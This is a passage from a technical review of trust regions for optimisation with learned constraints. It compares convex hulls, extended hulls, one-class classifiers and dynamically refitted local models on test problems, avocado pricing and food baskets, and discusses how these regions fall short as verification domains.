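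The paper reports 37,800 experiments with the extended hull, using seven standard test functions with 2 to 10 inputs and three kinds of model. The extended hull gave a smaller prediction error than the ordinary hull in over 60% of them, although the most common outcome was no difference. The next table gives median errors for four further problems, divided by the error with a box.

| Problem | Prediction error, hull | Prediction error, extended hull | Error in the best value, hull | Error in the best value, extended hull |
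|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of a quadratic function, 20 inputs | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Lowest point of a ball, 5 inputs | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Lowest point of a ball, 10 inputs | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 1.22 |
| Best prices for two products | 0.99 | 0.16 | 1.06 | 10.81 |

The prediction error was always smaller with the extended hull, but in the last three problems, where the model has to learn a constraint, the best value found was further from the true optimum. In the ball problem, the solution must have length at most 1, so the model has to learn the length of a vector. The median violation of this limit was zero with the extended hull, while with the ordinary hull it was 90% of the box's violation for 5 inputs and 19% for 10. Part of the extended hull's advantage comes from using only samples that appeared to be inside the ball, since averages of points in a ball are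 also in the ball.

Enlarging the extended hull usually increased the prediction error again. In the ball problem with 10 inputs, enlarging it by 5% of the box's diameter raised the prediction error from 0.05 to 0.07 but lowered the error in the best value from 1.22 to 0.77.

The paper also applied these regions to avocado prices in eight US regions, using a model of demand fitted to past sales. When the only limit on prices was a maximum of \$2.00, the optimiser chose that price in seven regions, for a predicted weekly profit of \$45.84 million. The prediction fell to \$39.51 million with a box, \$38.02 million with the hull and \$32.54 million with the extended hull. The true profit at these prices is unknown. The three highest predictions used prices at or beyond the edge of the data, whereas the prices chosen with the extended hull appeared to be among past prices.

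### One-class classifiers

A *one-class classifier* is trained on examples of a single kind and predicts whether a new point resembles them. The set of points it accepts can serve as a trust region, which doesn't have to be convex.

The *one-class support vector machine* places a smooth bump on some of the data points and accepts x if the weighted sum of their heights is large enough:

α₁ exp(−γ‖p₁ − x‖²) + … + α_k exp(−γ‖p_k − x‖²) ≥ ρ.

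Training sets the weights α and the threshold ρ, and the user chooses γ, which controls how narrow the bumps are. In the four-point example, the weights are equal by symmetry. If γ = 2 and the boundary passes through the data points, the region consists of four separate patches, each less than 0.1 wide. The property holds because the network's output is well above 0.5 on all of them, but the patches have almost no area. If γ = 1.3, the region excludes the origin but contains the point (0.45, 0), where the output is 0.45 and the property fails. Choosing γ therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of clusters.

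An *isolation forest* consists of trees that split the data at random values of random coordinates. A point far from the others usually ends up alone after a few splits. Shi and colleagues accept a point only if it passes through more than a set number of splits in every tree. Each leaf of a tree is a box, so the accepted region is a union of boxes. A verifier could handle these one at a time, though there may be very many boxes.

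They compared these regions on 210 problems, using seven test functions and three kinds of model. The table gives the average improvement over a search without a trust region. In the first column, 100% means that the chosen point is as good as the true optimum.

| Trust region | Improvement in the true value | Reduction in the prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% |
| One-class support vector machine | 62.1% | 75.2% |
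| Covariance ellipsoid | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% |

Regions that stay close to the middle of the data have an advantage in these experiments, because the data were Gaussian with their mean at the true optimum. The Gaussian data also suit the ellipsoid, whose size came from the 95% Gaussian rule, but it did only slightly better than the hull.

Shi and colleagues report that the isolation forest was also faster than earlier methods, but *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* found it slower than the hull. With a neural network as the model, the median solving time was 24 seconds for the isolation forest and 0.23 seconds for the hull, and setting up the problem took another 40 seconds. The two implementations may differ in ways that affect these times. The exponentials in the support vector machine's condition are even harder for standard mixed-integer solvers,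 which need linear or quadratic constraints.

### Refitting the region at every step

Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026), in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, replace the single model and region with a sequence of local ones. Starting from a point in the hull of the data, their method repeats these steps:

1. Select data points near the current point.
2. Fit a simple model to them, trying different model complexities and numbers of points, and keep the one with the smallest test error.
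3. Find the best solution according to this model within the hull of the selected points, and move there.

The test problem had three variables and 100 noisy data points. A polynomial fitted once to all the data led to a solution that violated the true constraint by more than 32,000. The paper mentions no trust region for this polynomial, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of local models from the effect of staying near the data.

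The local method ran for 30 steps. In 16 of them, the model's test error was below 0.15, the level that Öztekin and colleagues treat as reliable. In all 16, the local model predicted that the solution met the constraint exactly. The true value was within 1 of the prediction in 15 of these, but the solution satisfied the true constraint in only 6. In a step with high test error, the model predicted that the constraint held, but the solution violated it by 974. That solution was inside the hull of the 30 data points used for the model, so being inside the hull doesn't by itself make predictions accurate, though the high test error did indicate that the model was less reliable.

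On 5,000 food baskets, the local method found the same basket as optimisation over a neural network fitted to all the data. The local method used small decision trees and solved problems with less than a quarter as many variables. Two different models rarely give identical solutions when the learned constraint affects the result, so the nutritional requirements probably determined this basket on their own.

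Öztekin and colleagues also describe a Mahalanobis ellipsoid as an alternative trust region, though their current implementation uses only the hull. They centre the ellipsoid on the current point and use the pseudoinverse of the local covariance matrix, which exists even when the data don't vary in some directions. The pseudoinverse assigns zero distance to movement in those directions, so the ellipsoid is unlimited in them, whereas the hull has zero width in them. They also allow for the small addition to the diagonal described earlier, which limits the ellipsoid in every direction.

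### One good point or every point

An optimiser chooses its own input, so it can always choose one inside the trust region. Most possible food baskets are outside the hull, but the food programme only needs a cheap and palatable one inside it. A message filter must handle whatever messages other people write, whether or not they are inside the region. The hull of the CIFAR-10 training images contained none of the test images, yet an optimiser could still find a point in it. High accuracy at the point an optimiser chooses is therefore not evidence that the trust region covers other inputs.

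Most of these experiments also involve between 2 and 25 inputs, far fewer than the 384 coordinates of a sentence embedding.

The searches also differ in when they can stop. A good solution is enough for designing an engine, even if a better one exists. For larger networks, Yang and colleagues use methods that guarantee only a *local minimum*, a point with no better point close by. In verification, a local minimum above the required limit does not prove that the output always stays above it, because the output may be lower elsewhere in the region. Their mixed-integer formulation can find the true minimum, but only for small problems.

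An average result can be good enough for optimisation. If the food baskets from an enlarged hull have an average palatability of 0.5, some may score lower. A planner can check each basket before sending it, but a single lower score would refute a verification claim that every basket in the hull scores at least 0.5.

A more basic problem with the extended hull as a verification domain is that it can make a property hold for any network, however badly trained. Suppose every training output is at least 0.5. An input is in the extended region only if the input and its prediction together form a weighted average of the training vectors, so the prediction must also be at least 0.5. In the four-point example, where the output is 1 at every data point, the region shrinks to the edge of the diamond, the only part of the hull where the network's output is exactly 1. This removes the origin and every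 other counterexample without changing the network.
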